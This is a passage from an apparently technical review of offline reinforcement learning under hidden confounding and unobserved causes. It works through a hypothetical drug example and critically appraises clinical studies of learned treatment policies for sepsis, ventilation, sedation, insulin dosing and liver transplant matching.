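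A larger penalty does not help either. Both options have 500 records, so a lower confidence bound subtracts the same amount from each, and CQL treats them alike. With a very large λ, the policy imitates the doctors, but it has no access to severity, so it can match only their overall treatment rate, giving the drug to a random half of patients. The death rate is then 26.25%, compared with 25.5% under the doctors.

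### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

A hospital can still ask how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) builds this question into policy learning. The method assumes that hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of treatment, p/(1−p) for a probability p, by at most a number Ω. Ω = 1 means no hidden confounding. Based on the chart alone, every patient in the example has a 50% chance of getting the drug, so the odds are 1. The doctors' actual odds were 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so Ω is 4 here.

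To undo the bias, each treated patient would have to count in proportion to μ(a|s)/μ(a|s, u), where u is the hidden cause. Severe cases would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and mild ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and the death rate with the drug would come out at the correct 22.5%. The hospital does not know who was severely ill. With Ω = 4, though, it knows that every weight lies between 0.625 and 2.5 and that the weights average 1. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, give the lowest average return under any such weights:

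w E[X] + (1 − w) CVaR_α(X), where α = 1/(1+Ω) and w = μ(a|s) + (1 − μ(a|s))/Ω

Here α expresses how much the doctors may have known that the record lacks, and has nothing to do with a dislike of bad luck. A matching formula with the best outcomes gives the highest possible average. For the example, the ranges are:

| Odds limit Ω | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if no one does |
|---|---|---|
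| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 | 50.5–75.3% | 73.0–86.5% |
| 4 | 41.9–79.4% | 55.0–88.8% |
| No limit | 33.5–83.5% | 41.0–91.0% |
| Truth | 77.5% | 70% |

The ranges start to overlap once Ω exceeds about 1.8. A hidden cause of that strength raises some patients' chance of getting the drug from 50% to 65% and lowers others' to 35%, which seems quite possible for something doctors can see at the bedside. Beyond that point, it is impossible to tell from the record which option is better, and adding more patients would not narrow the ranges. At Ω = 2, the range for the drug excludes the true value because that limit on Ω is too low.

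Choosing the option with the better worst case would still withhold the drug at Ω = 4. Kallus and Zhou instead look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline. In the example, no change is certain to help, so a hospital that already treats everyone would continue to. They prove that the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The proof requires a correct odds limit, bounded outcomes, and some minimum chance of each treatment for every patient. The baseline must also be a rule that uses only the chart, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will match doctors who can see severity.

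Hormone therapy after menopause is a real example of this problem. In an observational study, women who took it had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but in the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the treatment arm early because heart disease had become dangerously common. The women who chose the therapy may have had healthier habits. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment. With a moderate bonus, ordinary methods did worse than treating no one, while the robust method did better than treating no one for some values of Ω. With a large bonus, nearly everyone should have been treated, and the robust method did worse than an ordinary one because it was too cautious about recommending treatment.

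Ω has to be chosen by judgment. A common approach is to leave out recorded variables one at a time and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, though some, such as age, had a larger effect. The hospital then has to decide whether it could have missed a variable as important as age. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that offline data cannot verify the absence of hidden confounding. Newer work improves the statistics but still depends on this judgment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds doubly robust estimates and limits on the loss in large samples. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) states that such bounds are fit for decisions only if the assumed sensitivity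 model is correct.

### Hidden causes over many decisions

For sequences of decisions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou replace the average in fitted Q iteration with their formula. They assume that the hidden cause is drawn at every step independently of the previous state, action and hidden cause. This assumption fails when the hidden cause is, for example, an illness severity that lasts for a patient's whole stay.

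In a simple linear model, the gap between ordinary and worst-case values grows linearly with the number of steps if the effects of past states fade, and exponentially if they build up. It grows only logarithmically with Ω. On a public set of sepsis records, with a reward of +1 for leaving the hospital and −1 for death, the ordinary learned policy had a clearly positive value for most patients. At Ω = 2 its average worst-case value was negative, so a modest hidden cause could be enough to make it do more harm than good. At Ω = 3 even the policy trained for the worst case had mostly negative values.

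Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without an odds limit and assume only that rewards are bounded. Their value for an action is

μ(a|s) × (recorded reward + γ × average next value) + (1 − μ(a|s)) × (lowest possible reward + γ × lowest next value)

For a single decision, this gives the lower ends of the "no limit" row in the table. The method was tested on 12 Atari games in which the learner could not see part of the screen that the demonstrator used, such as the opponent's position in Pong. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, the method averaged 1.04, and ordinary deep Q-learning averaged 0.10 on the same kind of data.

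That is surprisingly good for such a pessimistic bound, but I would not read it as a result about fixed datasets, because the demonstrator kept supplying new games during training. The formula also lowers the value of rarely chosen actions, much as CQL does. None of the competing methods had any such protection, so some of the gain may come from ordinary pessimism.

### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

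In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) train several models of how the record could have been produced, each with its own hypothetical hidden variable. In the drug example, exactly the same record could come from doctors who chose at random and a drug that kills people, or from doctors who based their choices on severity and a drug that saves lives. Pace and colleagues call the variance of an action's value across such models delphic uncertainty. It would remain even with infinite data and no randomness in outcomes, so it is neither epistemic nor aleatoric.

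Their learner subtracts λ times this variance from CQL's targets. In the two worlds just described, survival is 67% or 77.5% with the drug and 82% or 70% without it. The variances are 0.0028 and 0.0036, so both options get almost the same penalty, and λ would have to be about 180 to reverse their order. The penalty is more useful when one treatment is much less ambiguous than the others.

Pace and colleagues tested the method on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays after removing some of the variables. With 14 variables hidden, it scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for CQL and 59.6 for imitation. With only age hidden, it scored 66.5 and CQL scored 64.4. With nothing hidden, there was no gain (67.6 versus 68.2). They used the removed variables to score the policies fairly, which would be impossible if a cause were truly missing from the data. There is also no guarantee that any of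 a handful of trained models will be close to the real world, and training them takes a lot of computation for large problems.

Additional information can help more with confounding than a more conservative objective can. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most work on confounded offline data relies on causal inference, for example with an instrument. An instrument, such as a temporary drug shortage, changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one, and *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests an index of other illnesses as a proxy for frailty. Steier reports that suitable proxies or instruments can give valid confidence intervals for a policy's value, though these are wider than they would be without confounding. Randomising the treatment removes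 the confounding, but it requires the hospital to run a trial rather than learn only from existing records.

### When the current state is not enough

The Bellman equation also assumes that the recorded state is enough to predict what follows. This assumption can fail even if doctors had no information beyond the chart.

Suppose drug A works 80% of the time as a first dose and 40% of the time as a repeat, and the state does not include earlier doses. Half of the recorded doses of A were first doses, so its recorded success rate is 60%. Drug B works 55% of the time, for first and repeat doses alike, so the learner picks A at every step. Most doses are then repeats, and A's success rate falls towards 40%, even though 60% was accurate for the mix of doses in the data. A larger penalty would not have prevented this, since both drugs have plenty of records.

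The obvious remedy is to add history to the state, either as a count of doses or through a neural network with memory, but this reduces coverage. Adding the last three doses, with five possible levels each, can split one state into 125, each with far fewer records and a larger penalty.

Memory does not solve the problem of hidden confounding. In the Atari tests of Li and colleagues, deep Q-learning with a memory network scored 0.09, no better than without one. Pace and colleagues report that long histories worsen the distribution shift between the policy that collected the data and the learned policy. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) found that a standard learner without access to key parts of the state reached less than half the performance of one with access to the full state, and that adding good offline data did not help.

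Missing history, unlike hidden confounding, can be detected in the logged data. A hospital can check whether earlier states and doses improve predictions of the next state once the present state and dose are known. If they do, the state is incomplete. A negative result does not rule out hidden confounding, because a hidden cause drawn independently at each step can bias the data without making the past informative. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that their assumption is partly testable in this way.

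### A future unlike the record

If the patients, the staff or the disease change, the logged data no longer represent the environment where the policy will be used. A larger penalty for thin data does not protect against this, but the robust methods described earlier can. How much change they allow for, like Ω, has to be set using information from outside the data. Training on early years and testing on later ones can show how much has already changed, which gives a starting point for that choice.

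### Harms the reward leaves out

A learner improves what the reward measures. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients. Their reward combined short-term gas exchange with longer-term results such as survival and length of stay. Since nobody knows the right balance, they rescored each policy under other weightings. Of the 17,182 policies that had looked good, 44% turned out to be suboptimal.

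This check can expose a policy that depends on one particular weighting, but it can't expose a harm that the reward doesn't measure. If the record ends at discharge and a drug causes damage that appears a year later, the learner will treat the drug as harmless, however many patients took it. A larger penalty helps somewhat by keeping the policy close to what the doctors did, since they may have been avoiding the harm for reasons the reward doesn't include.

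Logged data may contain no cases of a rare harm, even when the reward function accounts for it. Suppose a drug's ordinary outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but one patient in 2,000 suffers a harm worth −100. The harm lowers the drug's average by about 0.05 and its CVaR at level 0.1 by about 0.5. A record of 4,000 treated patients has a 14% chance of containing no such case, and then neither estimate includes the harm's effect. If no cases appear among n patients, we can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

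A larger penalty can cover this kind of harm if someone has anticipated the harm. The penalty from Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the full range of possible outcomes, which is 101 here instead of 1. With 4,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the penalty on the average rises from 0.02 to about 2, so the learner will reject the drug in favour of almost any treatment known to lack this harm. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million patients.

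Using outside knowledge takes much less effort. If laboratory work or reports from other hospitals suggest that a drug can cause a rare reaction, the designer can add the reaction to the model with an estimated probability, or prevent the policy from giving the drug to patients at risk.

### Choosing the penalty and the risk level

Ma and colleagues chose CODAC's penalty weight by testing policies in the simulator, and Rigter and colleagues chose 1R2R's risk level the same way. Users who have only logged data cannot tune like this because they have no simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes how an algorithm's measured performance changes with the number of live evaluations used for tuning, a number that published comparisons often omit.

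The risk level α represents how much a hospital, for example, cares about its worst outcomes. This is a matter of values that no dataset can settle. The penalty weight λ compensates for errors in the estimates, so data can in principle help to choose it. 1R2R uses α for both purposes, so once α has been tuned for performance, it no longer represents the hospital's preference.

Training policies with many settings and keeping the one whose critic predicts the highest value is a simple way to tune offline, but a bad way to choose λ. A penalty lowers the predicted values on purpose, so this rule would favour the least cautious setting. In the walker test described earlier, it would have selected O-RAAC, whose predicted return was thousands of times too high, over CODAC, which performed better. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses the rule for a system that holds buses at stops to keep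 them evenly spaced, and reports that four of its policies kept more regular gaps than a policy trained by live interaction.

Off-policy evaluation works better, but it also has settings to tune. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers tuned these evaluators with live data too. It proposes TOReL, which tunes a learner from the dataset alone, and reports that TOReL found settings with high live returns across different algorithms and datasets. These results are encouraging, but the tests do not cover a missing cause like the one in the drug example. Researchers are still studying how to choose the evaluator, as the titles of *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) indicate.

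Picking the highest of many estimates also introduces upward bias again. If 20 values of λ gave equally good policies, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.09, as in the ten-step dosing example, the highest estimate would be about 0.17 too high on average. Splitting the data into training and test sets, as described earlier, avoids this bias.

However, new records from the same hospital do not remove hidden confounding. In the drug example, any evaluator that assumes the chart records every confounder will estimate 82% survival for a policy that treats no one, when the truth is 70%. It will therefore rank highest whichever λ leads to the least treatment.

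## Use in medicine

The best-known early attempt to learn treatment policies from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimated return was higher than that of the doctors in the records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes successors that added patients' histories, models of the circulation and medical knowledge. The paper concludes that such policies depend strongly on the state, the reward, the evaluation method and how well the records cover the recommended actions.

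Roggeveen and colleagues warn that estimates can become extremely biased and unstable when a policy recommends actions that doctors rarely took. Using mortality as the outcome makes this worse because it gives only one signal per patient. They limited their own ventilator policies to recommendations within one step of the current pressure or oxygen setting. This prevents sudden jumps, but several small steps can still lead to settings that the records barely cover.

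### Four policies trained with conservative Q-learning

Several newer studies use conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong et al., 2022) applies it to ventilator settings. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung et al., 2024) applies it to a sedative that may prevent delirium, or acute confusion. Zhang and colleagues used it for steroids in sepsis. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng et al., 2026) uses it to decide when a patient on the waiting list should accept a donor liver.

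| Study | Records | State | Actions | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondrup and colleagues | Intensive care in Boston, every 4 hours for 72 hours | 36 variables | 343 combinations of breath volume, pressure and oxygen | +1 if alive at 90 days, −1 if not |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul, every 6 hours | 35 variables | Doses from 0 to 1.5 μg/kg/h in steps of 0.1 | +1 for a stay without delirium, −1 for delirium |
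| Zhang and colleagues | 3,070 patients with sepsis, daily for up to 7 days | 17 variables | Ten dose categories | +1 for survival, −1 for death |
| Melehy and colleagues | 43,595 transplant candidates, at each new severity score | The candidate and one possible donor | Wait, leave the list or transplant | +1 for a successful transplant or recovery, −1 for death on the list, −4 for a failed transplant |

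Kondrup and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the return of their policy, DeepVent, at 0.743 (standard error 0.005). The doctors' actual return was 0.502 (0.007). If discounting is ignored, these returns correspond to 90-day survival of 87% and 75%. That would mean that changing three ventilator settings during the first three days prevents almost half of all deaths, which is hard to believe. A policy trained only to imitate the doctors scored 0.572, 0.07 more than the doctors. Imitation can filter out some unusual bad choices, but the gap may also mean that fitted Q-evaluation overestimated the returns.

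DeepVent was trained with a discount factor of 0.75, which shrinks the final reward to less than 1% of its size over 18 four-hour steps. Its early decisions therefore depended very little on survival at 90 days. The published estimates evidently use a milder discount, since they would otherwise be close to zero. The training also included a reward at each step based on the change in a severity score. The printed formula rewards a rise in the score, meaning a sicker patient, but this is probably a sign error in the text.

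CQL prevented some alarming recommendations. Double Q-learning without CQL's penalty often chose breath volumes above 15 ml per kg of ideal body weight, a range associated with lung injury, and its estimated values exceeded 1, the highest possible return. DeepVent, which uses CQL, mostly chose 5 to 7.5 ml per kg. Its average estimate stayed below 1, even for the quarter of patients who had at least one extreme measurement at the start. But an estimate below 1 can still be far too high, and a policy that stays close to the doctors' choices will usually avoid extreme settings anyway.

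Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, combined Q-learning with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to measure how reliable a prediction is. Their policy avoids uncertain actions in unfamiliar states. They estimate from patient records that it would give better 90-day survival than other methods.

### Two evaluations of one sedation policy

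Lee and colleagues evaluated their sedation policy with fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling, and tested it on another 274 admissions in Salzburg. The table gives estimated returns with 95% confidence intervals.

| Hospital and method | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) |
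| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) |

The methods can be checked against the doctors' recorded outcomes. Delirium occurred in 810 of the 2,531 Seoul admissions, so the doctors' average return was 0.36 before discounting. The importance sampling estimate of 0.28 is consistent with this, but fitted Q-evaluation gave −0.05. Its error for the doctors, the only policy with a known value, was therefore about 0.33, or three-quarters of the 0.44 advantage it estimated for the learned policy. Its estimates for the doctors also ranged from −0.57 to 0.44 across five parts of the data, while importance sampling gave estimates between 0.27 and 0.29.

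Importance sampling can't settle the matter either. The learned policy differed so much from the doctors' that the 2,531 admissions provided only about as much information as three admissions treated under the learned policy. Some of the intervals extend above the highest possible return of 1, although ordinary weighted importance sampling cannot produce values above that limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that they need larger datasets before moving to prospective studies.

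The policy recommended about half the doctors' average dose. In the records, patients who developed delirium had received more of the drug than those who did not (0.236 versus 0.153 μg/kg/h). But doctors give agitated patients more sedation, and agitation can be an early sign of delirium. The policy may therefore have learned to withhold the drug because of hidden confounding.

### Steroids and donor livers

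For steroids in sepsis, fitted Q-evaluation estimated a return of 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96) for the learned policy and 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for the doctors. These values do not fit the reward. 38.6% of the patients died, so rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death average about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that adds up to 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Even if every patient earned this maximum for seven days, the doctors' average would be about 1.3.

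The estimates for 372 patients from other hospitals have the same problem. The policy scored 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) and the doctors 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74), although 32.3% of these patients died. The advantage of about 0.1 therefore can't be translated into lives saved. The learned policy gave steroids less often than the doctors did, but the study excluded patients who never received steroids, so it could not compare the policy with giving none at all.

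Melehy and colleagues counted how often their transplant policy's decisions differed from what happened to patients in a test set. They did not estimate the policy's return. The standard deviations below show variation between five training runs, not uncertainty about patients' outcomes.

| Measure | Learned policy | Transplant whenever the severity score reaches 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a match that had failed | 73% (SD 2) | 7% |
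| Gave a transplant to patients whose real one had succeeded | 93% (SD 1) | 95% |
| Gave a transplant to patients who had died or become too ill while waiting | 47% (SD 3) | 91% |

In 55% of the cases where the real transplant had failed, the learned policy gave the patient a different liver, but nobody knows how that transplant would have turned out. The policy could also offer the same liver to several patients, which let it make about 6,927 transplants, whereas only 5,334 patients in the test set had received one. In a stricter simulation that used each liver only once, it made even more transplants, about 7,382, but the donor pool was still much larger than in reality. Melehy and colleagues say the policy is not intended for operational use in its current form.

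All four CQL studies address limited data but maximise average return, so their objectives include no separate penalty for variable outcomes. The liver policy's penalty of 4 for a failed transplant reflects how bad failure is, not a preference for less variable returns. Compared with an alternative worth 0, the policy would accept a transplant only if the chance of failure were below 20%, instead of 50% if the penalty were 1.

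### Flagging treatments to avoid

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) argues that a fixed set of patient records can't reliably reveal the best treatment, but may be enough to identify dangerous ones. Its method, dead-end discovery (DeD), looks for states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. It flags treatments likely to lead to these states, and doctors choose among the rest.

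DeD learns two value functions without discounting. For Q_D, the reward is −1 for death and 0 otherwise, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. Fatemi and colleagues prove that

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

where P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D is the probability of immediate death, and M_D covers deaths that happen later despite the best possible care. Q_D equals −1 only if the treatment is certain to lead to a dead-end or immediate death. For Q_R, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, so Q_R is the highest achievable probability of survival.

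The safety rule limits how often a policy may use a treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, −Q_D is at least 0.8, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. But the rule can't always serve as a complete policy, because in a dead-end it forbids every treatment, and in other states the probabilities it allows may total less than 100%. For example, if only two treatments are available and each leaves at least a 60% risk of death, the rule allows each at most 40% of the time, for a total of at most 80%.

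If both values were exact, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and add no information. In practice, the two networks are trained separately and make different errors, so requiring both values to be low should reduce false alarms. DeD flags a treatment if both of its values fall below set thresholds, and it flags a state if the median of each value over all treatments falls below its threshold.

Fatemi and colleagues applied DeD to 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The state summarised each patient's history of 44 variables, and the actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They trained the networks with double Q-learning and no conservative penalty. A red flag required Q_D to be at most −0.25 and Q_R to be at most 0.75. A flagged patient therefore had an estimated risk of death of at least 25% after a typical treatment, whereas death is certain in a dead-end.

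In the test set, DeD identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because the test set had 2,660 survivors and only 282 deaths, these percentages correspond to about eight patients who died and five who survived and so, by definition, could not have been in a dead-end.

A correct prediction of death does not prove that the death was unavoidable. Some of the patients who died had asked to stop treatment, so a flag may predict that decision. Doctors also sharply increased fluids and vasopressors about four to eight hours before the first flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline, but doctors also raise doses because a patient is getting worse.

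### Adding CVaR to the warning

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average values with CVaR. Their version, DistDeD, learns the whole distribution of returns and adds a CQL penalty. CVaR is never higher than the average, so

−CVaR_α(Z_D) ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D

where Z_D is the random return with average Q_D. The stricter limit on treatment, π(a|s) ≤ 1 + CVaR_α(Z_D), therefore still satisfies the safety rule.

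Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD on the records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. They used 42 variables, hourly measurements and the same 25 kinds of treatment. On average, DistDeD warned ten hours earlier than DeD. The table shows how well four versions separated patients who died from those who survived, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

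| | Average return only | Whole distribution with CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for thin data | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| CQL penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change alone raises the score by about 0.11, but making both changes raises it by only about 0.02 more. With 167 deaths in the test set, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.02, so this additional improvement may be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that risk aversion explains the gain from CVaR. The return Z_D depends only on whether the patient survives, and for such returns, as noted earlier, CVaR never reverses a ranking by the average. It can, however, give different risks the same value. At α = 0.1, a 5% risk of death gives a CVaR of −0.5, but every risk of 10% or more gives −1. The higher scores must come from something else, such as a distributional network that learns better from the same records.

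Much of DistDeD's earlier warning may come from a lower risk threshold. In a simulated navigation task, it gave warnings roughly three steps earlier than DeD. But its threshold of −0.5 with α = 0.1 corresponds to a 5% risk with exact values, while DeD's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to 15%. On the hospital records, DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier than DeD.

DistDeD is meant to address both limited data and variable outcomes, but CVaR adds little because the reward is all-or-nothing. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments and say that nobody should use the system on its own to deny a patient treatment.

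### Comparing doses with those of clinicians

A stronger kind of evidence comes from comparing a policy's recommendations with those of experts. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a system trained on the records of 5,228 patients. It recommends hourly insulin doses for the first day after surgery, based on past blood sugar, organ function, mechanical ventilation and other features.

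Fitted Q-evaluation gave the following average returns, with 95% intervals:

| Test data | GLUCOSE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 920 patients from the same database | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) |
| 649 patients from other hospitals | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on the 920 patients, which biases the result for that group upwards. The advantage was 1.29 for that group but only 0.39 for the 649 other patients, who were not used to choose the model. Differences between the hospitals may also explain part of the drop.

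Two endocrinologists then worked out ideal doses for 20 patients with full hindsight, while GLUCOSE used only the information available at the time. For the ten patients from the original database, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the doctors who treated them (p < 0.001). For the ten from other hospitals, the average difference was 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the treating doctors (p = 0.003). Two further intensive-care specialists, who did not know where each plan came from, rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as those of experienced clinicians.

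The recommendations looked sensible to experts in these comparisons, but this cannot establish what would have happened to the patients. The comparisons are also weak evidence about rare harm, because only about 7% of patients in the records had dangerously low blood sugar, and a sample of 20 would contain one or two of them. GLUCOSE learns a whole distribution of outcomes, so it could be used to choose doses in a risk-averse way. But a policy that picks the dose with the best average outcome is still risk-neutral, and the estimated returns in the comparison are also averages.

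An insulin dosing system for type 2 diabetes went through a longer series of tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on 119,941 days of treatment from 12,981 hospital patients. The state includes blood tests, medication and blood sugar at seven times of day, and the action is an insulin dose. A learned patient model predicts how blood sugar will respond and provides a reward for good control. The policy trains inside this model and also learns to imitate doctors' doses, which limits how far it can move into states and doses that the data cover poorly. Neither the patient model nor the imitation makes the policy averse to variable outcomes.

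On 40 patients, the system's doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average. The figures for junior, intermediate and senior doctors were 1.46, 1.27 and 0.95 units. In a separate comparison, the panel preferred the system's plan to the treating endocrinologist's in about 64% of cases, and in 66% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later.

### When doctors happen to agree with the policy

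Many studies report that patients did better when their doctors made the choice the policy recommends. In the GLUCOSE study, blood sugar was within the target range most often when the doctor's dose matched the model's. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for their insulin system.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, compared anaesthetists' choices with those of their model, AIVE, for patients waking from general anaesthesia. AIVE uses measurements of breathing and circulation to decide every second how to assist breathing. They trained it on operations at one hospital and tested it on 2,146 others there and 406 at a second hospital. The longer the anaesthetist's choices differed from AIVE's, the more unstable the patient's breathing and circulation were (correlations of 0.25 and 0.22, both p <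 0.001).

A treatment with no effect can produce this pattern. Suppose 800 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill, and that 5% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones die whatever dose they receive. Doctors give a low dose to 90% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and a policy recommends the low dose for everyone.

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed with the policy | 720 mild, 40 severe | 52 (7%) |
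| Doctor disagreed | 80 mild, 160 severe | 68 (28%) |

Patients whose doctors agree with the policy are a quarter as likely to die as other patients, but only because they are less ill, and following the policy would not save anyone. The same could happen with insulin, because patients whose blood sugar is easy to control need routine doses that doctors and a model will both choose. In the anaesthesia study, a difficult awakening also leaves more time for disagreement and instability.

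Comparing patients with the same recorded condition would not remove hidden confounding. Better outcomes among patients whose treatment matched a policy's recommendations are therefore a reason to test the policy but are not evidence that it helps.

### Evidence from prospective studies

OVISS, a study by Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, used records from several hospitals to learn when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors usually add vasopressin once a patient needs a large dose of norepinephrine, the standard first drug for raising blood pressure. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 μg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice.

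*ABC’S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, reports that in randomised trials the relative risk of death with drugs of this kind was 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls for caution because the benefit in OVISS was larger than these results suggest. However, the trials don't rule out a benefit from better timing, and the guide cites evidence that timing and the choice of patients may matter.

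The randomised trial VASSPR, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, tests timing more directly. It compares hospitals that add vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 μg/kg/min with hospitals that wait until 0.4. Better outcomes with the earlier start would support the general direction of the OVISS rule, but they would not show that a rule tailored to each patient does better than a fixed threshold, because the trial does not use the learned rule.

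The diabetes system of Wang and colleagues has been used in patient care. In a first deployment with 20 patients, endocrinologists reviewed its plans and adopted 77.5% of them at the second review. In a later trial, 16 hospital patients received insulin for five days with the system's help. Doctors could reject its recommendations but accepted 90.2% of them.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
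|---|---|---|
| Average blood sugar, mmol/L (standard deviation) | 11.1 (3.6) | 8.6 (2.4) |
| Time in the target range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below the range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The fall in average blood sugar was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the trial had no control group. The patients had come to hospital to improve their blood sugar, and ordinary care with a hospital diet would probably have lowered it too. The results show that doctors can use the system for a few days under supervision, but not that using it is better than treating patients without it.

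No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with 16 patients, this rules out only rates above about 17% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, about 300 patients would have to complete the same treatment without a severe episode. Wang and colleagues say that a large randomised trial at several hospitals would help determine the system's benefits.
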